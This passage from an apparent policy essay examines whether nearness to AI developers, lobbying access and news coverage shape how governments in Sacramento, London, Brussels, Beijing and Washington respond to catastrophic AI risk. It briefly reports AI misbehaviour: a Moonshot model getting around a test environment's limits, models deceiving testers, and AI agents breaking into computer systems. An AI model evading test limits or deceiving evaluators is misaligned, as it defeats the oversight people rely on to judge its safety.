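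It is also unclear how much Bores's training contributed. Congress has several members with technical backgrounds, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, but it had passed no comparable law by late November 2026. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in California and New York, which made it much easier for one determined sponsor to pass a bill.

### London

DeepMind opened in London in 2010, when one of its founders, Shane Legg, was already saying publicly that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Despite the company's presence, British governments did very little about catastrophic risk from AI for more than a decade. The government's AI plan of March 2023 still emphasized innovation and light regulation.

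On May 24, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In June the government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce. Hogarth had recently published an essay about the dangers of "God-like AI" and owned a stake in Anthropic.

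The meeting seems to show access leading to attention, but the government had already promised £100 million for the taskforce in April. By the time of the meeting, ChatGPT had been out for six months, and a widely reported open letter had called for a pause in AI development. Two of the three visitors ran companies in San Francisco and had to cross an ocean to attend, although Hassabis could have had the same conversation at any time in the previous 13 years.

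At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. The institute gave the British government its own technical staff and early access to some American models, which was more than it had gained from having DeepMind nearby. However, the companies cooperated voluntarily, and Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

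The UK Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, then postponed them. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. That month it also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, shifting its emphasis towards crime and national security, and announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day to use AI in public services. The legislators who signed ControlAI's statement were still asking for the promised rules in May 2026.

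People who fear regulatory capture would point out that Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and nothing suggests he expected the jobs when he arranged the summit. Britain's closeness to the companies may have helped it take the danger seriously, but it also gave ministers reasons not to annoy the companies.

Having AI developers in London also seems to have drawn ministers' attention to the risk more than Parliament's. ControlAI found that most of the legislators it briefed, a year or more after the summit, were only slightly familiar with AI.

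### Brussels and Paris

The first binding rules on catastrophic AI risk among these cases came from Brussels, which has no frontier developer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mostly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, members of the European Parliament added duties for companies that make general-purpose models.

In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, the French, German and Italian governments objected to binding rules for these models. They wanted the makers to follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral, a promising Paris startup a few months old. Cédric O, President Macron's former minister for digital affairs, advised the company and owned shares in it. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced about $500 million in funding, largely from German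 industrial companies.

This is the clearest case of a nearby developer making a government less willing to regulate. The closeness was more political and economic than geographic, since Aleph Alpha is based in Heidelberg, about 300 miles from Berlin. The companies also don't fully explain the governments' positions. Italy took the same position without a comparable company, and Macron wanted Europe to catch up with the United States and China regardless of what happened to Mistral.

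The three governments won only some of what they wanted. In December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that places the strictest duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk." The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law's preamble includes problems with human control among those risks. All 27 member states approved the text in February 2024. The law took effect that August, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

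Unlike the companies that Sunak met, Mistral was trying to catch up, so new rules threatened to slow it down before it had much to sell. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was openly skeptical of talk about AGI, whereas Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all signed the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If the British and French governments relied on their local developers for information, the British would have heard that the danger was serious and the French that it was exaggerated.

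The EU may have found it easier to regulate AI because most of the companies affected were American. Distance would then have been a political advantage, but it would not have helped the EU judge the risk more accurately. The EU also had a large bill already in progress, to which the European Parliament could add rules for new models. The UK had no such bill in 2023.

### Beijing

In China, scientists usually have more direct access to leaders than American scientists do. Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to the government and advise senior officials, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. In February 2025, people from this circle launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart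 to Britain's AI safety institute. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

Singer and colleagues think that including these experts in the Bletchley summit and the statement on extinction made AI safety a more legitimate subject in China. The new association mainly represents China in international discussions, and they suspect that the government backed it largely for that reason. When they wrote, the association did not test models itself.

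Company founders also have access to national leaders, but they don't necessarily use it to warn them about AI risk. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping, although the company is based in Hangzhou, about 700 miles from Beijing. At the time, China's leaders wanted to spread AI quickly through the economy and depend less on foreign technology.

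Official documents nevertheless addressed the risk fairly early. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the first explicit scenario to a safety framework from September 2024, which said a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and seek power. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, guidelines for AI agents told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control."

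The strongest language appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. This warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan criticizes export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries.

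*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for slowing down. Only two months earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call to slow AI development as "fearmongering." In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) attribute much of that hostility to what Amodei wrote about China, including his request for tighter export controls. They found more skepticism than outright rejection among Chinese experts, and growing concern among some influential ones.

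Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had a different explanation for any lack of alarm. According to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), he suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that American companies were debating. If so, officials in Beijing could have close ties to local engineers and still hear few warnings, because the engineers haven't yet built anything that frightened them. This explanation may already be out of date, because in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI, found a way around the limits of a test environment. An American company, Frontier Security, reported the incident, so knowing what a model can do evidently depends more on being able to test it than on being near its developer.

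### Near to whom?

Nearness alone does not predict well how these governments have acted. Brussels had binding rules before Sacramento, and New York's legislature passed its bill before California had a law in force. London, the closest to a leading developer, was the first to build a body that tests models but still had no binding rules in May 2026. It could easily be a coincidence that nearer governments seem more inclined to study the danger and less inclined to restrict companies, because there are only six places and they also differ in party control, legal powers and economic interests.

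The choice of places also biases the comparison, because most of them are well known for having acted on the risk. A fairer comparison would include Ottawa, which is a few hours from the developer Cohere in Toronto, and Olympia, the capital of Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. It would also measure attention the same way everywhere, perhaps by the share of parliamentary questions about loss of control.

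Changes over time are more informative, because each government's distance from developers stayed nearly constant while its attention changed. Westminster became interested 13 years after DeepMind arrived, and Newsom returned to the kill switch two years after vetoing it. Campante and Do found that people far from a state capital know less about its politics, but their research can't explain sudden changes like these. New models, public alarm and incidents are better explanations. Nearness may still have affected how each government responded to them. For example, Sunak could quickly get introduced to the right people, and Wiener already had a bill to build on.

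Nearness probably had the most effect in Wiener's case, where the warning can be traced from lab employees to a state senator to a bill. But the same industry helped to stop the first bill, and the law that eventually passed requires much less of companies. Federal lawmakers can also learn from that law without repeating the dinners. The FRONTIER Act already overlaps heavily with the laws in California and New York.

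## Whose views get a hearing: personal contacts and access

State senator Scott Wiener heard about AI risk because people he trusted invited him to dinner. Most people with an opinion about AI don't know a legislator that well. They have to ask for a meeting, hire someone who can get one, or write a letter and hope an aide takes it seriously. Researchers have tested how well each of these approaches works, though mostly on issues other than AI.

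### Donors and constituents

In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action sought cosponsors in Congress for a bill banning a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, to request a half-hour meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only about a third of the offices, chosen at random. Those offices read that "local campaign donors" wanted to meet, and the others read about "local constituents." In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman compared whom the offices sent to the meetings.

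| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told about donors (64) | Offices told about constituents (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The gap in the first row is based on only eight offices in one group and three in the other, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

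The emails never suggested that the donors had given to the member being contacted. Someone who writes large checks to a member and knows them personally probably gets better treatment than the experiment found. But the experiment measured access and provided very little evidence about influence. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

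In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors did better when they asked cities and towns in five states for public records. This hardly contradicts the result from Congress, because officials are legally required to answer a records request, while members of Congress can refuse a meeting and have little time for them.

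### What lobbyists sell

A company can also pay a lobbyist to get it a meeting. Lobbyists who used to work in government charge more than others. They often say this is because they understand policy, but it could instead be because they know people in government.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated the value of contacts from the value of policy knowledge by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, these lobbyists knew as much about policy as before but had lost a contact in the Senate. Revenue from the contracts they worked on fell by an average of 24%, or about $182,000 a year for the typical former aide. That amount is contract revenue, often from work shared with colleagues, and not the aide's own pay.

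The timing supports the explanation that lobbyists were selling their connections. Their revenue had not been falling beforehand, it dropped within six months of the senator's departure, and three years later it was still about 20% lower. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that the loss depended on the senator's committees, at 36% for the Finance Committee and 31% for Appropriations. Lobbyists whose former boss had sat on neither committee had no detectable loss.

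Their clients evidently thought that access was worth paying for, but the study can't show whether they got the laws they wanted.

In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists. Nobody records whom lobbyists talk to, so Bertrand and colleagues treated a campaign contribution from a lobbyist to a politician as a sign that the two knew each other. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defense committee, for example, the lobbyists connected to that politician tended to take up defense too. If they had been hired for their knowledge of health care, they would have stayed with it.

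Clients also paid more for connections than for expertise. A contract cost 8 to 10% more if at least one lobbyist on it knew a politician who dealt with the subject, but only 3 to 5% more if at least one specialized in the subject. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but they were more willing to hear from the other party's lobbyists if those lobbyists were specialists. Still, specialists from the other party made up under 8% of the lobbyists connected to the average politician, while nonspecialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

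When spending on an issue rose, most of the lobbyists who moved into it were nonspecialists. If AI has followed that pattern, many of the people who lobby on it know Washington much better than they know AI. They could tell an aide that a client is worried about a patchwork of state laws, but would struggle to explain how often a model tries to deceive its testers and what that means.

### How Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt

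Alexander Sachs, who took Albert Einstein's letter about atomic bombs to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, had the kind of connection that these lobbyists sell. He was an economist at an investment company, not a physicist, but he had worked on Roosevelt's first presidential campaign and could get an appointment.

Physicists had already approached the government without such help. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months several laboratories suspected a chain reaction was possible. In March 1939, Enrico Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, went to Washington to explain this to Navy officers. The Columbia University dean who introduced him had written to the Navy that he thought the odds were against it. Fermi was cautious too, and the Navy did little more than offer a small research grant.

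Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, was much more worried that Germany would build a bomb first. In July he and Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Einstein, who hadn't thought of a chain reaction in uranium but quickly understood it. They first planned to warn Belgium, because its colony in the Congo had rich uranium deposits. An acquaintance then introduced Szilard to Sachs, who thought the warning should go to Roosevelt and offered to deliver it himself. The letter Einstein signed is dated August 2.

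Sachs did not see the president until October 11, 70 days later. Germany had invaded Poland in the meantime, and Sachs wanted to wait until Roosevelt had time to listen. By late September Szilard was wondering whether to find someone else.

When the meeting finally took place, Sachs presented his own summary of the danger instead of relying on the letter. Roosevelt replied that the point was to make sure the Nazis didn't blow them up, and told an aide that this required action. Sachs had secured the meeting, and he also knew how to explain the physics in terms of a threat that Roosevelt already understood.

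The government acted slowly. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the federal standards bureau, and it met ten days later. One of the Army's representatives was openly skeptical. The committee agreed to $6,000 for experiments, and the money arrived the following February. Einstein signed a second letter in March 1940, but it changed little.

More specific evidence did more to speed up the project. In the summer of 1941, a British committee estimated that about 25 pounds of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain in August to find out why no one had responded, and discovered that Briggs had put the British papers in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. Vannevar Bush, who by then ran the government's wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, almost two years after Sachs's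 visit, and Roosevelt told him to speed up the work.

Roosevelt had therefore heard the warning and believed it, but for two years he left the matter with an official who had little money and little sense of urgency. A developer who persuades a president about AI could face the same problem, especially since the national security officials surveyed in 2026 knew of no procedure for responding to a loss of control. The physicists were also asking for research to get ahead of Germany, which a president would readily approve as war spread. If they had wanted him to stop all work on uranium, Sachs's friendship might not have been enough to persuade him.

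This is only one case, remembered because the warning eventually led to action, and nobody has a list of the correct warnings that never reached a president.

### What aides think voters want

Few people reach a president or even a member of Congress. Most deal with aides, who decide what to pass on and try to judge what voters at home would think of it.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested that judgment in August 2016. They asked 101 senior aides what percentage of their constituents supported five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide, and compared the guesses with estimates from large opinion surveys. More than 80% of the aides called constituents' opinions or messages very or extremely important to their advice, but 91% underestimated support for background checks and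 78% did so for carbon limits.

Aides with longer experience in Congress were no better at judging what voters thought, and neither were those working for a member in a close race. Aides tended to assume that voters agreed with them. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups made larger errors. This might mean that the groups misled them, or that aides who already misread their voters prefer to talk to such groups.

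Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues tried to settle this with two experiments. In one, they asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. The share was 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

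The other experiment was about donors. Half of the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their boss's campaign. Aides gave only a number, so nobody could tell whether a particular aide had counted the donor. The average was 2.84 without the donor and 3.30 with it, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective after talking to a donor. But the sample was so small that the margin of error runs from zero to almost all aides.

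The experiment with letters is more convincing, but each version went to only 17 to 36 aides, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part in the survey. If the result is right, groups that warn about AI have a problem, because people who write to Congress through a safety campaign belong to the category that aides trusted least. Frontier developers can't benefit much from the trust in employees' letters either, since most of their American staff live in a few cities. A company that builds or runs data centers in many districts could benefit more.

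Besides receiving mail, offices contact stakeholders to ask for their opinions, according to Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*. This presumably helps organizations that aides have already heard of, so an aide would call a trade association before a new nonprofit.

### Do average citizens have any influence?

If donors meet more senior people and aides misjudge voters, government policy might follow the wishes of the rich. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known test of this in 2014. They took 1,779 proposed changes in federal policy that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each one happened within four years. They estimated support for each proposal among people with the median income and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent the economic elite. They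 also counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

When Gilens and Page considered average citizens alone, going from the lowest level of support to the highest raised the estimated chance of a new policy by 64 percentage points. When they put average citizens, the affluent and interest groups into the same calculation, the figure for average citizens fell to 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 76 points for the affluent and 56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and several newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy.

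Bashir (2015) reanalyzed the same data and found that the two income groups disagreed on only 185 proposals, about one in ten. In those cases, average citizens got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time. This is a strong objection to the headlines but a weaker one to Gilens and Page, who accept that ordinary people often get what they want when the affluent want it too. The 47% may also overstate average citizens' influence, because they were more likely to oppose change when the two groups disagreed, and most proposed changes fail anyway.

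Bashir also argued that the calculation could not reliably separate two groups whose preferences were so similar. In a simulation in which average citizens had substantial influence, the method estimated their influence as near zero more than 20% of the time. Gilens replied that the simulation had discarded about 95% of its artificial data in a way that produced this result. Without that step and another questionable one, the rate was below 1%. Gilens seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

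The most recent criticism concerns Gilens's earlier research on the same data. *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026) quotes Peter Enns's argument that that research's core result comes from Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each of several groups disappears when the groups are combined. Suppose, for example, that among foreign policy proposals, those with 30% support from average citizens pass 40% of the time, and those with 50% support pass 50% of the time. Among tax proposals, those with 50% support pass 30% of the time, and those with 70% support pass 40% of the time. In both areas, proposals with more support pass more often. But if there are equal numbers of each kind, the combined rate is 40% at every level of support, and average citizens appear to have no influence.

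The claim that average citizens have no influence on policy is not well established. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* reviews 25 studies, some of which find no advantage for the affluent, and a few of which find that the poor or the middle class do better.

These data are also of little use for studying the people who finance AI politics. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns (2026) cites research showing that the political networks of the very rich can require annual donations larger than that. Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a single AI super PAC network. Gilens and Page's three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in what government did. The influence of a few very rich people could explain much of the rest, but so could many other factors.

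### Who testifies about AI

Congressional hearings are one of the few kinds of access that anyone can observe. Committees choose the witnesses, so the witness lists from five prominent Senate hearings on AI show whose views they thought worth hearing. A Judiciary subcommittee held the first four hearings, and the Commerce Committee held the last.

| Hearing | Company executives | Academics | Former company insiders |
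|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| July 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| September 2023 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Nine of the 17 witnesses were company executives, and no witness represented a union or a civil rights group. These hearings are far from a random sample, because famous executives are part of what makes a hearing prominent. Other committees have held dozens of hearings on narrower subjects, such as AI in health care or banking, and the witnesses there may have been quite different.

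The witnesses' employers are also a poor guide to what they said. All three witnesses on the July 2023 panel, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warned of grave dangers. When Sam Altman testified in May 2023, he asked senators to require licenses for the most capable models. Two years later, when his access was at least as good, he told them that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

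### Policymakers who ask a chatbot

AI companies can now reach policymakers without meeting them, through the AI tools that policymakers use. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports on a survey by Penta Group, a consulting firm, of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. 27% of respondents said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI about level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues.

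Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% to 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% to 23%). Thirteen percent of Democrats avoided AI entirely in their work, compared with 5% of Republicans.

This could help people whom the usual system leaves out, such as an aide who knows no AI researchers but can ask a chatbot why some of them fear losing control of AI and get an answer in a minute. But the companies with the most at stake in AI policy train the models that give these answers. Their training choices could affect how alarming an answer sounds, even if they intend no bias, and no lobbying disclosure would record that influence. Penta's figures cover policy in general, so they don't show how many officials ask chatbots about AI, or whether the answers make them more or less worried.

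### Alarm or reassurance

Money and personal contacts can help people get a hearing whether they are promoting AI or warning about it. An office that sends its chief of staff to meet donors would presumably do so whether the donors expect AI to cure cancer or kill everyone. Since 2023, people who fear an AI catastrophe have funded fellowships, lobbyists and super PACs of their own, and Anthropic's executives can get meetings that most critics of the industry can't.

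Overall, though, the system probably favors people with a reassuring message. Companies that want lighter rules have more lobbyists and longer-standing relationships. It is also easier to argue that no new law is needed, because Congress usually does nothing. In Gilens and Page's data, according to Bashir, even changes that at least 80% of median-income Americans supported happened only 47% of the time. At that rate, Ted Lieu's bill has roughly even odds at best, even with the 86% support he cites for requiring a way to shut down AI systems. The same inertia can hurt the companies when they want a new law, as it did when Congress twice refused to block state AI rules.

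Some warnings about AI get a better hearing than others. Hacking, biological weapons and competition with China already have agencies and committees responsible for them, and an official can respond by ordering tests or spending money, as Roosevelt could when warned about a German atomic bomb. Concern about losing control of AI has wealthy sponsors but fits less easily into any official's job, and some of its advocates want a halt to development, which would cost powerful companies a great deal.

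Private meetings most disadvantage concerns that have no rich sponsor, such as biased software that screens job applicants or benefit claims. The people affected rarely know a senator's former aide, and aides may not see their letters as representative. Their best chance of being heard is often to have a reporter write about what happened to them.

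## How news coverage puts AI risk on the political agenda

A senator who has no time to meet someone harmed by an AI system may still read about that person in the newspaper. Such a story can change what an official pays attention to in three ways. It may tell the office something new. It may suggest that voters will soon ask about the subject, which matters even to aides who already knew the facts. It also gives the senator a reason to speak, because the reporter needs someone to comment that day.

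These possibilities have different implications for the argument about distance. If coverage mainly informs officials, it can partly make up for most of them not having friends in San Francisco. If it mainly shows officials what voters care about, it will influence them whether or not they understand AI. The members of Congress who called for regulation after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 could have been responding in any of the three ways.

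### Stories on randomly chosen dates

Editors cover what people and politicians are already discussing, so it is hard to tell whether coverage causes attention or follows it. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) addresses this problem with an experiment in which American news outlets agreed to run certain stories at randomly chosen times. The project took almost five years to coordinate, and 33 outlets, most of them small, took part in the main experiment.

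In each of 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news, then randomly chose one of them for publication. Afterwards they compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in each week.

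Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, the articles produced about 13,000 extra posts, roughly 10% of a normal week's total. More people joined the discussion, so the increase didn't come only from enthusiasts posting more often. The balance of opinion moved 2.3 percentage points toward the position the articles took. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally.

That is a large effect for about three small outlets, and famous newspapers may have a larger one. King and colleagues looked informally at a surprise New York Times story about fracking and drinking water, and saw posts about water quality and related issues rise by more than 300% for a day. But the experiment didn't measure how officials reacted, and none of its 11 policy areas was technology. The effect it found had also disappeared by about the sixth day, whereas a bill can spend months in committee.

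### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money.

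Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether news coverage of a disaster makes US government relief more likely. They examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the federal Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19%. Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of coverage. To avoid this, Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics, which kept disasters off the news without making them less serious.

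A typical disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the network news if it struck during the Olympics, and its chance of receiving relief was about 13% instead of 19%. Other busy news periods, when the evening news spent longer on its top three stories, had a similar effect.

Big events might distract officials as well as journalists, but this seems unlikely to explain the results. The Olympics result held when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the Games that had caused political disputes, and the busy-period result held when they dropped the busiest third of each year. It is also hard to see why an ambassador would be keener to declare a disaster when there was little else on the evening news, unless coverage mattered.

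News coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points for disasters that were only just newsworthy, with a margin of error of about 49 points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some disasters get relief even without coverage and many small ones get none even with it.

This is the best evidence that coverage changes what a government does, but the decision was unusually easy. An ambassador could declare a disaster and spend up to $25,000 from an existing program for that purpose. Congress can't regulate AI that way. A closer parallel is an executive decision under existing powers, such as the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

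The networks also favored certain kinds of disaster. A drought has to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of coverage. People gradually handing decisions over to AI is more like a drought, while an AI model breaking out of a test is more like an eruption, because it happens on a particular day and reporters can describe it.

News coverage of a disaster depended much more on how many people it killed than on how many it affected, while relief depended about equally on both. If news about AI works the same way, biased hiring software will get less coverage than its effects deserve, because it can harm many people without killing anyone.

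Networks were also about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered a similar one on another continent in the previous three days. In a series of AI incidents, each new one may therefore be more likely to make the news.

### Whose attention legislators follow

Politicians also try to influence the news, so in *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) studied who takes up issues first. They collected about 651,000 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from ordinary users and 36 large news outlets. They used a computer model to sort the tweets into topics and kept the 46 that were political issues. They then tested whether a rise in one group's attention to an issue predicted a later rise in another's.

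Members of Congress followed the public's attention more than they led it, and they responded most to their own party's supporters. When those supporters increased their attention to an issue by 10 percentage points for a day, the party's members of Congress gave it about 3 extra points in total over the next 15 days. The same increase among a random sample of users was followed by 1.5 to 2 extra points. Changes in the news outlets' attention also predicted later changes in Congress better than changes in Congress predicted later changes in the news.

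These patterns don't prove causation, as Barberá and colleagues acknowledge, because an outside event might reach one group before another. AI also wasn't among the 46 issues. Still, the results support the view of OpenAI's Chris Lehane that politicians mostly follow voters, though they follow some voters more than others. A member of Congress may care less about a poll showing that most Americans want AI regulation than about whether the party's keenest supporters are talking about it. Groups such as Humans First, which recruits Trump supporters, may have understood this.

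### Who speaks in stories about AI

If coverage gets officials' attention, it matters whom reporters quote. In 2018, nearly 60% of the AI articles in six British outlets were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* reported that more of the sources came from industry than from any other group.

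Company sources still dominated AI coverage in at least one major newspaper several years later. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. In those articles, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, and only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Barakat also noticed that reporters called people from the industry "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert." The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat works for a firm that is critical of the industry's power.

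Quoting the industry doesn't necessarily make coverage flattering. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined 208 articles from three leading American newspapers in the year before July 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The tone was generally cautious, but more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* similarly reports that newspaper coverage in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023 was more critical than people had assumed.

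Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* criticizes coverage for being led by industry sources and for including too many sensational stories about killer robots and extinction. These criticisms can both be true because some of the executives whom reporters quote have warned of extinction themselves. Counting industry sources therefore can't show whether the coverage makes readers more or less worried.

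Which executives get the attention may matter more. Carma, a company that measures media coverage, evaluated 12,000 articles from 2025 in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%, although Anthropic presents itself as the more cautious company. Those figures predate the alarm over Mythos, so Anthropic's share has probably risen.

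### Which dangers the stories are about

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms mentioned in English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the share of American articles that mentioned each of four kinds of risk. An article could mention several, and the last two columns leave out outlets nearer the center.

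| Risk | All American outlets | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Extinction belongs to a fifth category, safety failures and limitations, which appeared in 20% of American articles. That category also includes ordinary errors, so the share of articles about extinction must be smaller. In this category, left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might escape human control or wipe out humanity.

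The two sides also meant different things by malicious use. Right-wing outlets worried that the government would "make AI woke," while left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right content. A Republican aide and a Democratic aide who both read a lot about AI risk may therefore have different dangers in mind.

Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so their sample probably underrepresents the newspapers that many officials read. Two other studies provide some of the missing evidence. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) found that the New York Times and Wall Street Journal most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thesis on established American media, lists five main fears: disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms, environmental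 harm and existential risk. By 2024, then, extinction was a familiar subject in the news but far from the main one. Coverage of loss of control has very likely grown since AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to "pause giant AI experiments." Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025).

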